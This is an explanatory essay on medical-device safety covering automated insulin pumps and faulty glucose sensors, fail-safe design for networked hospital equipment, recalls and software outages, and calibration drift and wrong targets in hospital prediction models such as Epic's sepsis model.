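These figures exclude people who never started. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites a diverse group of adults in which 31% of those with an automated system had never turned on its closed-loop feature.

Lal and colleagues found that, at every visit, people who used automatic mode more had better long-term glucose control. Good control may partly explain the greater use, since people who already manage their diabetes well will find it easier to keep up with calibrations. Still, people learn to get rid of a fallback mode that comes on too often, as they do with an alarm that sounds too often, and in the pump's case they also lose the automatic therapy.

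Medtronic designed the 780G partly to reduce exits from closed loop. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared it directly with the 670G. Adolescents and young adults spent more time in the target range on the 780G, with similar time in hypoglycaemia and fewer alerts. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* cites data from everyday users of the 780G, Control-IQ, DBLG1 and the open-source Loop. For each system, the median time in closed loop was more than 80%. Toddlers and preschoolers using Control-IQ at home reached 97.5% in *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*.

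The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate. The 780G's main trial had no control group, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic. The trial excluded anyone who had recently had severe hypoglycaemia or had no caregiver in the building at night. For Loop, the dropout rate depends on how one counts people who stopped sending data. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, 77 participants (14%) did so within six months, but only 15 (3%) were known to have given up the system. In a 2026 study, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 4 of 80 children and adolescents (5%) went back to injections within six months. That is far below the 30% who abandoned the 670G in Berget's study, but it excludes anyone who kept the pump and switched off the automation.

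Insulin pumps became more convenient partly because newer glucose sensors don't need routine calibration with finger-prick tests. The tests were a nuisance, but they also provided a second measurement of glucose from a different instrument. Without them, the pump relies only on the sensor's readings.

### A sensor that reads low

A reading that is wrong but believable can pass every check for missing data or impossible values.

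Suppose a pump normally gives 1 unit of insulin an hour. The wearer's true glucose is 130 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 60 and stays there. The pump suspends insulin to prevent hypoglycaemia, as it should at a true level of 60. After four hours the wearer has missed 4 units. If each unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the missing insulin is worth

$$1\ \tfrac{\text{unit}}{\text{hour}} \times 4\ \text{hours} \times 50\ \tfrac{\text{mg/dL}}{\text{unit}} = 200\ \text{mg/dL}$$

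True glucose then rises towards about 330 while the display still shows 60. The figure is rough because earlier insulin keeps working for a while and the rise is delayed. A wearer who trusts the display may also eat sugar to treat the supposed low, which pushes glucose higher. Suspension, which is meant to protect against hypoglycaemia, causes hyperglycaemia when the low reading is false. Limiting each suspension to two hours would halve the missing insulin, but it would also restart insulin in a person who really was low.

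Unlike a stuck sensor, one with a constant offset still tracks changes in glucose, and the danger depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. If the sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low and the algorithm targets 100, the pump stops insulin at first. Glucose then rises, the reading rises with it, and delivery resumes. The pump ends up holding the true level near 160, which is too high but not an emergency. If the sensor reads 60 too high, the pump brings the reading to 100 and the true level to 40, which is severe hypoglycaemia.

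The Cambridge protocol reflects this difference. Participants checked the sensor against a finger-prick test before breakfast and before the evening meal, and recalibrated it if it read more than 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) above the blood test. The recalibration rule did not cover a sensor that read too low. The researchers based these instructions on simulations of the risks of high and low glucose.

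In November 2025, Abbott began a recall of some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors that could give incorrectly low readings, a problem it traced to one of several production lines (Abbott, 2025). The recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, about half of which had probably already been used or expired. At that point the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. By 7 January 2026, 860 serious injuries and seven deaths had been reported, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February the agency put the recall in its most serious class.

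This was a manufacturing fault in a sensor, not an AI failure. The FDA describes harm from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin in response to a low reading. Neither the agency nor Abbott attributes any of the injuries or deaths to an automated pump. The reports describe events associated with the problem, which does not prove that the sensor caused each one. The recall matters for automated pumps because some systems, including CamAPS FX, can use the same sensor, the Libre 3. A false low reading can cause a pump to suspend insulin when it shouldn't, just as it can lead a person to skip a dose.

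Abbott found the fault through internal testing. It advised wearers to use a blood glucose meter whenever the readings didn't match how they felt. That helps a person who is awake and notices symptoms, but rising glucose may cause few symptoms in its first hours.

### A safety layer over a learned controller

An engineer can work out what a three-term formula will do with any input, even if the formula is wrong, but this is much harder with a controller that has learned its behaviour from data. One remedy is to let the learned controller propose a dose and have a separate, much simpler program decide how much of it the patient gets. The simpler program does the same job as the interlocks that AECL added to the Therac-25. The FDA's guidance mentions "supervisory layers", meaning parts of the design that determine when a device changes mode.

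For an insulin pump, a minimal layer could apply this rule:

$$d = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G \le G_{low} \\ \min\left(d_{prop},\; d_{max},\; A_{max} - A\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{prop}$ is the dose that the controller proposes and $d$ is the dose that the pump delivers. $G$ is the glucose reading, $G_{low}$ the level at which insulin stops and $d_{max}$ the largest single dose. $A$ is the insulin still active in the body, calculated from the pump's record of past doses, and $A_{max}$ is the most that the layer allows. (If $A$ is already above $A_{max}$, the dose is zero.)

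Suppose a wearer's glucose reading is 180 mg/dL and the controller proposes 5 units of insulin. The wearer already has 3.2 units active, and the safety layer caps active insulin at 4 units, so the pump delivers at most 0.8 units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the 4.2 units withheld would have lowered it by a further 210 mg/dL, which exceeds the original reading. The layer applies the same cap whatever the reason for the proposed dose, so it can stay small enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

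Engineers usually test a design like this in simulation before anyone wears it, a procedure described in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*. They write equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin, vary the parameters widely to create many synthetic patients, and run the algorithm on each. They can then inject faults, for instance by cutting off the sensor, adding noise to its readings or jamming the pump. The FDA recommends testing against such disturbances and showing that the device responds as intended. Repeating the same faults with the safety layer switched off would show how much protection the layer provides.

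A clinical trial can't easily answer that question, because it tests the whole system at once and serious failures are rare. In the 780G's trial, nobody had severe hypoglycaemia during the study phase of about 14,000 person-days. By a common statistical rule, if no events occur in $n$ days, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per day, which here means up to one severe episode per person every 13 years. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a substantial risk over the decades that someone may wear the device. Simulation can cover millions of days, but only with the faults and physiology that its designers thought to include.

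The safety layer usually takes its glucose reading from the same sensor as the controller, so a wrong reading affects both. The Cambridge rule runs in separate code, but that does not protect the wearer from a sensor error. It suspended insulin at a reading of 4.3 mmol/L, or about 77 mg/dL. If the sensor read 60 mg/dL too high, as in the earlier example, the rule would not act until the true level had fallen to 17 mg/dL, by which time the wearer could be dying.

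The cap on active insulin is more reliable because it uses the pump's record of doses, not the glucose reading. It limits the harm from a falsely high reading but doesn't help with a falsely low one, when the danger is too little insulin. A designer could require a minimum dose at all times, but the pump would then also give it to people whose glucose really was falling.

The layer needs other evidence about the patient, and the pump already holds some of it. After two hours without insulin, the wearer in the earlier example has missed 2 units, so glucose should have begun a rise of about 100 mg/dL. If the reading is still flat at 60, the sensor may be wrong. Exercise or alcohol could also explain it, so restarting insulin automatically would be risky, and the sensible response is to wake the wearer for a finger-prick test. A second sensor could provide the comparison without waking anyone.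 But two sensors from the same faulty production line might give the same wrong reading, so the second measurement should come from a different kind of instrument.

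## Connected equipment when a network or remote service fails, 2009 to 2026

A second instrument could reveal a faulty glucose sensor, but it is usually part of another device, often from another maker. The two devices must be connected, and that connection can fail even when both devices work.

Medical devices now use several kinds of connection. In a hospital, a pump may respond to readings from another company's monitor. A trained model on a remote server may receive a scan and return a score. At home, a phone app may show what an insulin pump is doing and instruct it to deliver a dose. Manufacturers also send software updates over the air, which can fix or introduce a fault in thousands of devices within days.

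Regulators traditionally assess a complete product from one company. Lee and colleagues use the term "virtual medical device" for a set of devices that a clinician connects at the bedside, perhaps in a combination nobody has tried. No single company made the whole set, so it is unclear who must show that it is safe. In 2010 the usual answer was to avoid the problem. King, Arney and colleagues wrote in *Prototyping Closed Loop Physiologic Control With the Medical Device Coordination Framework* (2010) that FDA rules allowed data to flow only one way, from devices to displays and records.

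### The integrated clinical environment

ASTM's *Medical Devices and Medical Systems* (2009), a standard better known by its number, F2761, proposed an orderly way to let data flow in both directions. It covers equipment from different manufacturers connected around one seriously ill patient, an arrangement it calls an integrated clinical environment, and it divides the work:

- Devices measure or treat the patient. Each carries a machine-readable description of what it can measure and which commands it accepts.
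- The network controller keeps a list of connected devices, checks their identity and carries data and commands between them on time.
- The supervisor is a computer that runs clinical apps and keeps them from interfering with one another. Each app does one job, such as stopping a pump when a patient's breathing slows, and declares which devices it needs.

The standard was meant to let regulators certify each part separately and hospitals then combine the parts. Lee and colleagues point out that it describes only an architecture, without detailed requirements for the parts. Researchers supplied some of this detail in an open-source version. Its supervisor does not start an app if a required device is missing or the network is too slow, and it alerts the app if a device disconnects unexpectedly.

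Timing is a problem even when every device works correctly. During laser surgery on the throat, the ventilator must reduce the patient's oxygen before the laser fires, because a laser that cuts the breathing tube in concentrated oxygen can start a fire inside the patient. If the supervisor sends both commands at once, the network may deliver only the laser command. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* (Zhao and Yang, 2017) therefore puts the commands in separate rounds. The supervisor tells the ventilator to cut the oxygen, waits for confirmation and only then enables the laser.

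Every device depends on the supervisor, which can also fail. Zhao and Yang replace it with several computers that each calculate the commands. The design needs $3f + 1$ computers to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, and a device acts on a command only when $f + 1$ computers send the same one. Tolerating one faulty computer therefore takes four computers and two matching commands. This protects against a broken or compromised computer but would do little about a programming error that all four share.

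At least one reseller now lists ASTM's standard as inactive. A newer interoperability standard, AAMI/UL 2800, retains the ASTM standard's principles, according to UL's *Medical Device Interoperability*.

### A pump that needs permission to run

King and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used opioid pumps as a test case. They note that nurses typically check patients on these pumps every four hours. A monitor may sound an alarm between checks, but the pump keeps running until someone stops it. Their prototype connected a pump to an oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through a finger clip, and to a breathing-rate monitor. Its supervisor monitored both readings and disabled the pump if they suggested an overdose. They demonstrated the prototype at a trade conference in October 2009 with a mix of real and simulated devices and no patients.

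If a supervisor sends a pump only "start" and "stop" commands and the network fails just as the patient's breathing slows, the stop command never arrives. Mangharam and Pappas describe a better design in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*. The supervisor gives the pump permission to run for a limited time and keeps renewing it while the readings are safe. If the readings become dangerous, or if the network, the oximeter or the supervisor fails, the permission expires and the pump stops by itself.

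How long can each permission last? The researchers divide the patient's condition into safe, alarming and critical regions. Let $t_{crit}$ be the shortest time in which a patient can pass from the start of the alarming region to the critical one. Everything needed to halt the overdose has to fit into that time, and Mangharam and Pappas list these worst-case delays:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Oximeter reports the reading | 1 s |
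| Network carries the message | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor decides | 0.2 s |
| Pump processes the command | 0.1 s |
| Pump motor stops | 2 s |
| Patient's body responds | 10 s |
| Total | 13.8 s |

A reading crosses the network to reach the supervisor, and the command crosses it again to reach the pump. If 0.5 seconds covers only one crossing, the total is 14.3 seconds.

Mangharam and Pappas leave $t_{crit}$ as a symbol and derive it from a simple model in which oxygen saturation falls exponentially towards a floor $C_{min}$ at a rate $\alpha$. If the alarming region begins at a saturation of $H_1$ and the critical region at $H_2$, then

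$$t_{crit} = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{H_1 - C_{min}}{H_2 - C_{min}}$$

Suppose the floor is 70%, the alarming region starts at 90%, the critical region starts at 80%, and $\alpha$ is 0.01 per second. Then $t_{crit}$ is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 seconds. In the worst case, the supervisor grants its last permission on a reading taken just before the patient enters the alarming region, the network then fails, and the pump runs until that permission expires. A permission of length $L$ is therefore safe only if $L + 13.8 \le 69$, so $L$ can be at most 55 seconds.

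A designer might make each permission last 35 seconds and renew it every 10. Treatment would then continue if a busy network lost two renewals in a row, but stop if it lost three. A shorter permission limits the overdose more tightly but leaves more patients in pain when the Wi-Fi drops briefly.

The 35 seconds should start when the oximeter takes the reading, not when the message arrives. Otherwise, a message delayed in the network for 40 seconds would let the pump run for another 35 seconds based on a reading that was already too old.

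The Pennsylvania group checked such designs with software that searches every possible sequence of events in a simplified model for one in which the patient reaches the critical region. *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* reports that a simple controller from earlier literature was unsafe under some failures. In *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012) extended the work to a design that stays safe when the network fails.

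The proof depends on its model of the patient, and the 10 seconds allowed for the body's response look optimistic. According to King and colleagues, an opioid given into a vein slows breathing the most 5 to 10 minutes after the dose, so the effect of a dose given two minutes before the pump stopped could keep growing for another three to eight minutes. In a January 2012 version of the slides, Mangharam and Pappas leave the patient's response out of the sum. The oximeter may also react late, because oxygen can fall after breathing has become inadequate. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring exhaled carbon dioxide, which reveals the problem much sooner but is more expensive and more invasive. The timed permission solves the network problem fairly convincingly, but recognising an overdose early enough is harder.

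### The same rule with a blood-pressure drug

Stopping is the wrong default for a drug that sustains blood pressure. Suppose a pump for such a drug has the same 35-second permission, and the Wi-Fi fails for five minutes. The pump stops after 35 seconds and stays off for almost four and a half minutes. If the drug's effect halves every two minutes, only about a fifth remains when the network returns. A patient who depended on the drug could be in cardiac arrest, even though the patient was stable and the pump was working when the outage began.

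If the pump stops receiving commands, it should keep infusing this drug and call someone. As with an insulin pump that loses its sensor, the last command may have been a brief extreme, so the average rate over the previous few minutes is probably a better choice than the last rate, provided the patient was stable.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automatic vasopressor pumps, warns that communication failures can cancel the benefit of good sensors and algorithms. It calls for acknowledged messages, synchronised clocks, consistent units and a safe response when any component becomes unavailable. According to the review, frequent small dose changes are more precise but add network traffic and react to noise, while larger, less frequent changes may come too late if the patient deteriorates quickly.

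### What the device has to keep for itself

In both examples, the designer decides in advance what the pump will do if messages stop arriving and stores that default in the pump, where a network failure cannot affect it. Since the same pump may deliver either drug, a nurse could select the default when choosing the drug on the pump's screen.

Data, like permission, needs an expiry time. A risk score from a remote server can stay on a ward's screen for hours after the server has failed, looking just like a current one. The screen should show the score's age and, once the readings behind it are too old, replace the score with a message that the service is down. For an alarm, a cautious assumption about missing data may be better than a blank. Lee and colleagues describe an alarm that combined four vital signs and treated a sudden drop to zero as a low reading, so that a lost signal would tend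 to trigger it.

A device should also do as much as it safely can without the network. A bedside monitor can keep measuring and sound its alarms locally when it loses its connection to the nurses' station. Zhao and Yang build on a design in which the supervisor sends each device several commands at once, one for each of the next few rounds. If new messages stop, the device carries out the remaining commands and then enters its fail-safe mode. This covers short interruptions, although the device acts on increasingly old information as it goes through the list. A hospital that uses a remotely hosted model might keep a simple local rule as a backup, such as an alert for very low blood pressure, and tell staff when they have only that rule.

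The person at the bedside needs a control that works without a network. An emergency stop on a phone screen is useless when the phone is lost or its battery is flat. Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) tells users of its insulin pumps to rely on the pump itself if the phone loses its Bluetooth connection. It also warns that important alarms reach the phone only if the app is open or running in the background.

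### A phone app that drained an insulin pump

The pump in that warning was the subject of a large recall. On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect app for iPhones, which displays information from the t:slim X2 pump and has limited control over it. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. Each restart caused more Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

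The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024). By 15 April there were 224 reported injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and no deaths. Tandem's August announcement gives a lower total of 107 adverse events, including two hospitalisations, because it includes only events that the company had confirmed as high blood sugar or a need for medical treatment.

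The pump doses without the phone, so losing the connection would have done little harm. The damage came from the phone and pump communicating too often, which could drain the battery that every dose depended on. A pump could guard against this by limiting the power it spends on the phone connection and disconnecting when the battery runs low.

Tandem issued a first fix, version 2.7.1, in March, but some users continued to have the problem. The company released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, 190 days after the faulty version. In the meantime, it asked users to watch the battery closely, charge the pump before going to sleep and carry backup supplies.

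### The CrowdStrike outage and faulty updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Hospitals had the software, which is not a medical device, on computers that staff used to reach records, scans and monitoring systems. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled its non-urgent operations and appointments that day.

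Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who were already scanning hospital networks from outside, published an estimate of the damage in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Of 2,232 US hospitals, 759 (34%) had at least one service go offline around the time of the CrowdStrike update. Of the 1,098 services lost, the team classified 239 (22%) as directly relevant to patients, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. More than half of the services were back within six hours. CrowdStrike disputed the results because the researchers had not checked that the affected systems ran its software, and a separate Microsoft cloud outage on the same day may have caused some of the outages. The scan also could not detect equipment visible only inside a hospital, and it did not measure harm to patients, so the figures are best treated as a rough indication of scale.

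CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A device therefore has to be able to roll back to its previous software version on its own. A common method is to keep the old software in a second area of memory. The device starts the new version and runs its self-tests, and if these fail or the software keeps crashing, it restarts from the old copy.

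Makers can also release an update in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of devices. Waiting an hour at that stage would probably have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed computers almost at once. Tandem's fault took longer to cause harm. At the rate of injuries reported by mid-April, a first group of about 860 pumps (1% of 85,863) would have had only about two injuries in two months. Waiting for injuries would have endangered patients and provided little information. Tandem could have halted the release much sooner with a trigger based on battery use, which can be measured in every pump.

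### The Contec warnings and the US law on cybersecurity

In January 2025 the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec and also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. They described three weaknesses that together could let an outsider control a monitor or make it malfunction, and could send patients' data outside the hospital. A compromised monitor might display false vital signs, and staff might treat the patient based on them. The FDA knew of no related cyberattacks, injuries or deaths at the time. Researchers at the security company Claroty later argued that the main weakness was more likely poor design than a deliberate back door, although the risk to patients is the same either way.

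No software fix was available when the warnings came out. The FDA advised hospitals to unplug the network cable, disable wireless and use the monitor only at the bedside. It told hospitals that depended on remote monitoring, or could not switch off the wireless connection, to stop using the monitor. A monitor that works well locally can stay in use under this advice, but the ward then has to replace the remote alarms with people close enough to hear the local ones.

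Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made cybersecurity a legal condition for new devices. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to an attack. In guidance from June 2025 the FDA reads the second condition broadly, so that a Bluetooth link or a USB port can be enough. A company that applies to sell such a device has to:

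1. submit a plan to monitor and fix weaknesses found after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
2. maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
3. provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

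The law also lets the government add requirements by regulation. (Whether a change to a trained model needs fresh authorisation is a separate question.)

The duties apply to applications submitted from that date on, including those for changes to older products that need FDA review. They do not apply to devices already on the market that stay unchanged. The CMS8000 was in use well before the law, and CISA warned of other weaknesses in it in 2022. Hospitals keep monitors for many years, so equipment from before 2023 will remain on their networks for some time.

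Section 524B also conflicts with careful testing. A maker that rushes out a security patch may repeat Tandem's or CrowdStrike's mistake, but delaying the patch leaves patients exposed to the weakness it fixes. Rolling back a faulty patch exposes them again. The Contec advice is useful for other devices too, because if a device can run safely offline, its maker has time to test the patch.

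## Drift and wrong targets in hospital models, 2017 to 2026

A monitor that runs offline and is never updated at least behaves as it did when its maker tested it. For years, developers of hospital prediction models expected this consistency to keep a model safe once it had passed its test. They fitted the model to past patients' records, tested it on other patients, and then locked it so that the same input would always produce the same output.

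Researchers usually judged a model by one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) criticise the habit of calling a model validated once its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8, a cut-off with no scientific basis. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. One of their examples is a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The results varied so much that the actual number of deaths in a new hospital could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to almost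 twice the number predicted.

### Kidney-injury models over nine years

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed locked models for much longer than most developers had. They used 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They then tested each model, unchanged, on patients admitted over the next nine years.

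The models still ranked patients about as well as before, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but their calibration got worse. All seven increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury, while the share of patients who had it fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 17%, using the odds calculation from the earlier sepsis example.

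The seven models also diverged. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, but stayed small in the machine-learning models. Davis and colleagues link the general overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury. They link the differences between models to concept drift, a change in how risk factors relate to the outcome.

EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

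| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

Predicted deaths rose while actual deaths fell, possibly because surgeons took on riskier patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. By the end, a hospital with a typical mix of patients could have lost 5% of them, far more than average, and still had fewer deaths than the model predicted.

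Drift can be slower than this. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths remained effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how much worse a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 performed on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 of these later patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its original period. Because the speed of drift varies this much, no single expiry date would suit every model. Davis and colleagues recommended that hospitals update a model when its performance starts to fall quickly, and not only on a schedule of once or twice a year.

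### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, many probably without testing it on their own patients. The model was a regression formula built on records from three health-care organisations, and it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

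*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. It triggered alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

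The model therefore caught 843 sepsis cases, about one for every eight stays with an alert. That figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already given most of these patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about the label, the confirmed diagnosis that each prediction is checked against. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which are imprecise and do not mark the moment that matters to a doctor or a patient.

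Drift is unlikely to explain these results. The test began in the year the model was released, which left little time for drift, and the model probably never worked well at Michigan.

### The surge of alerts in spring 2020

The arrival of COVID-19 changed hospitals' mix of patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations, yet daily alerts from the Epic sepsis model rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

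The cancellations explain some of the increase in that share. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, or 14%. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, came from new alerts, and a sicker mix of patients could have produced many of those.

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, describe it in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient was now quite likely to have a virus, so the same temperature should have added less to the score. A locked model cannot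 adjust to this kind of change, which is called concept drift.

Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were correct, so the alert count does not prove this account. They point out that even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. The pause may therefore have been sensible whether or not the model had become less accurate. Nurses prompted it after noticing the problem on the wards, a year and a half before the comparison across 24 hospitals appeared.

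Most causes of drift are less obvious than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues group them into changes in technology (such as new laboratory equipment), in patients and settings, and in behaviour. A city hospital that takes over rural practices gets different patients. If insurers start to pay more for sepsis than for other diagnoses, doctors record more sepsis, even though no more people have it. Statistical tests can detect some of these changes, but a nurse or a laboratory manager may know about them first.

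### A score that followed the doctors' orders

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises at 2:15. At 3 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An ordinary accuracy test counts this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

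Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions of this kind. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and counted fewer of its predictions each time. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor had recognised the illness (lactate builds up in the blood in severe illness).

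| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct. Picking patients at random would have done about as well, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

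The Epic model's AUROC may also have fallen because the record contains less information early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis definition. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's loss could come from earlier, thinner data, and the rest from losing information about what the doctors were doing.

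The strictest test may also be a little unfair. The first order was a lactate test in 47% of the cases where the researchers checked, and doctors order lactate for patients with other problems too. Some of the excluded predictions might therefore have given a doctor new information. Still, the AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only predictions made before blood cultures, which doctors usually order when they strongly suspect an infection.

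The choice of which predictions to evaluate helps explain why published results for this model differ so much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and the lowest figure matches the result of Kamran's strictest test.

Image models can pick up doctors' suspicions in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and how urgently the doctor had requested the X-ray, because much of the model's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled the patient.

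The Epic model was misaligned because its target was sepsis that would eventually appear in the records, while a ward needs alerts about patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

### The second version of the Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that replaced the regression formula with a large set of small decision trees. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in live use at four US health systems, including Michigan, over 227,091 hospital and emergency visits (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version ran silently in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients.

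The new version was better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is fairly strong evidence that Epic fixed the worst of the problem that Kamran and colleagues had found.

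False alarms remain common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The threshold score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted, the model would have given a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

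According to Epic, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives.

### Health-care cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case of a wrong target, commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The programmes were for people with the greatest health needs, but because records contain no direct measure of need, the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

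The US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Although sick people generally cost more, using cost as a substitute for illness therefore understated how sick Black patients were, and they had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. Among the patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, 17.7% were Black. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

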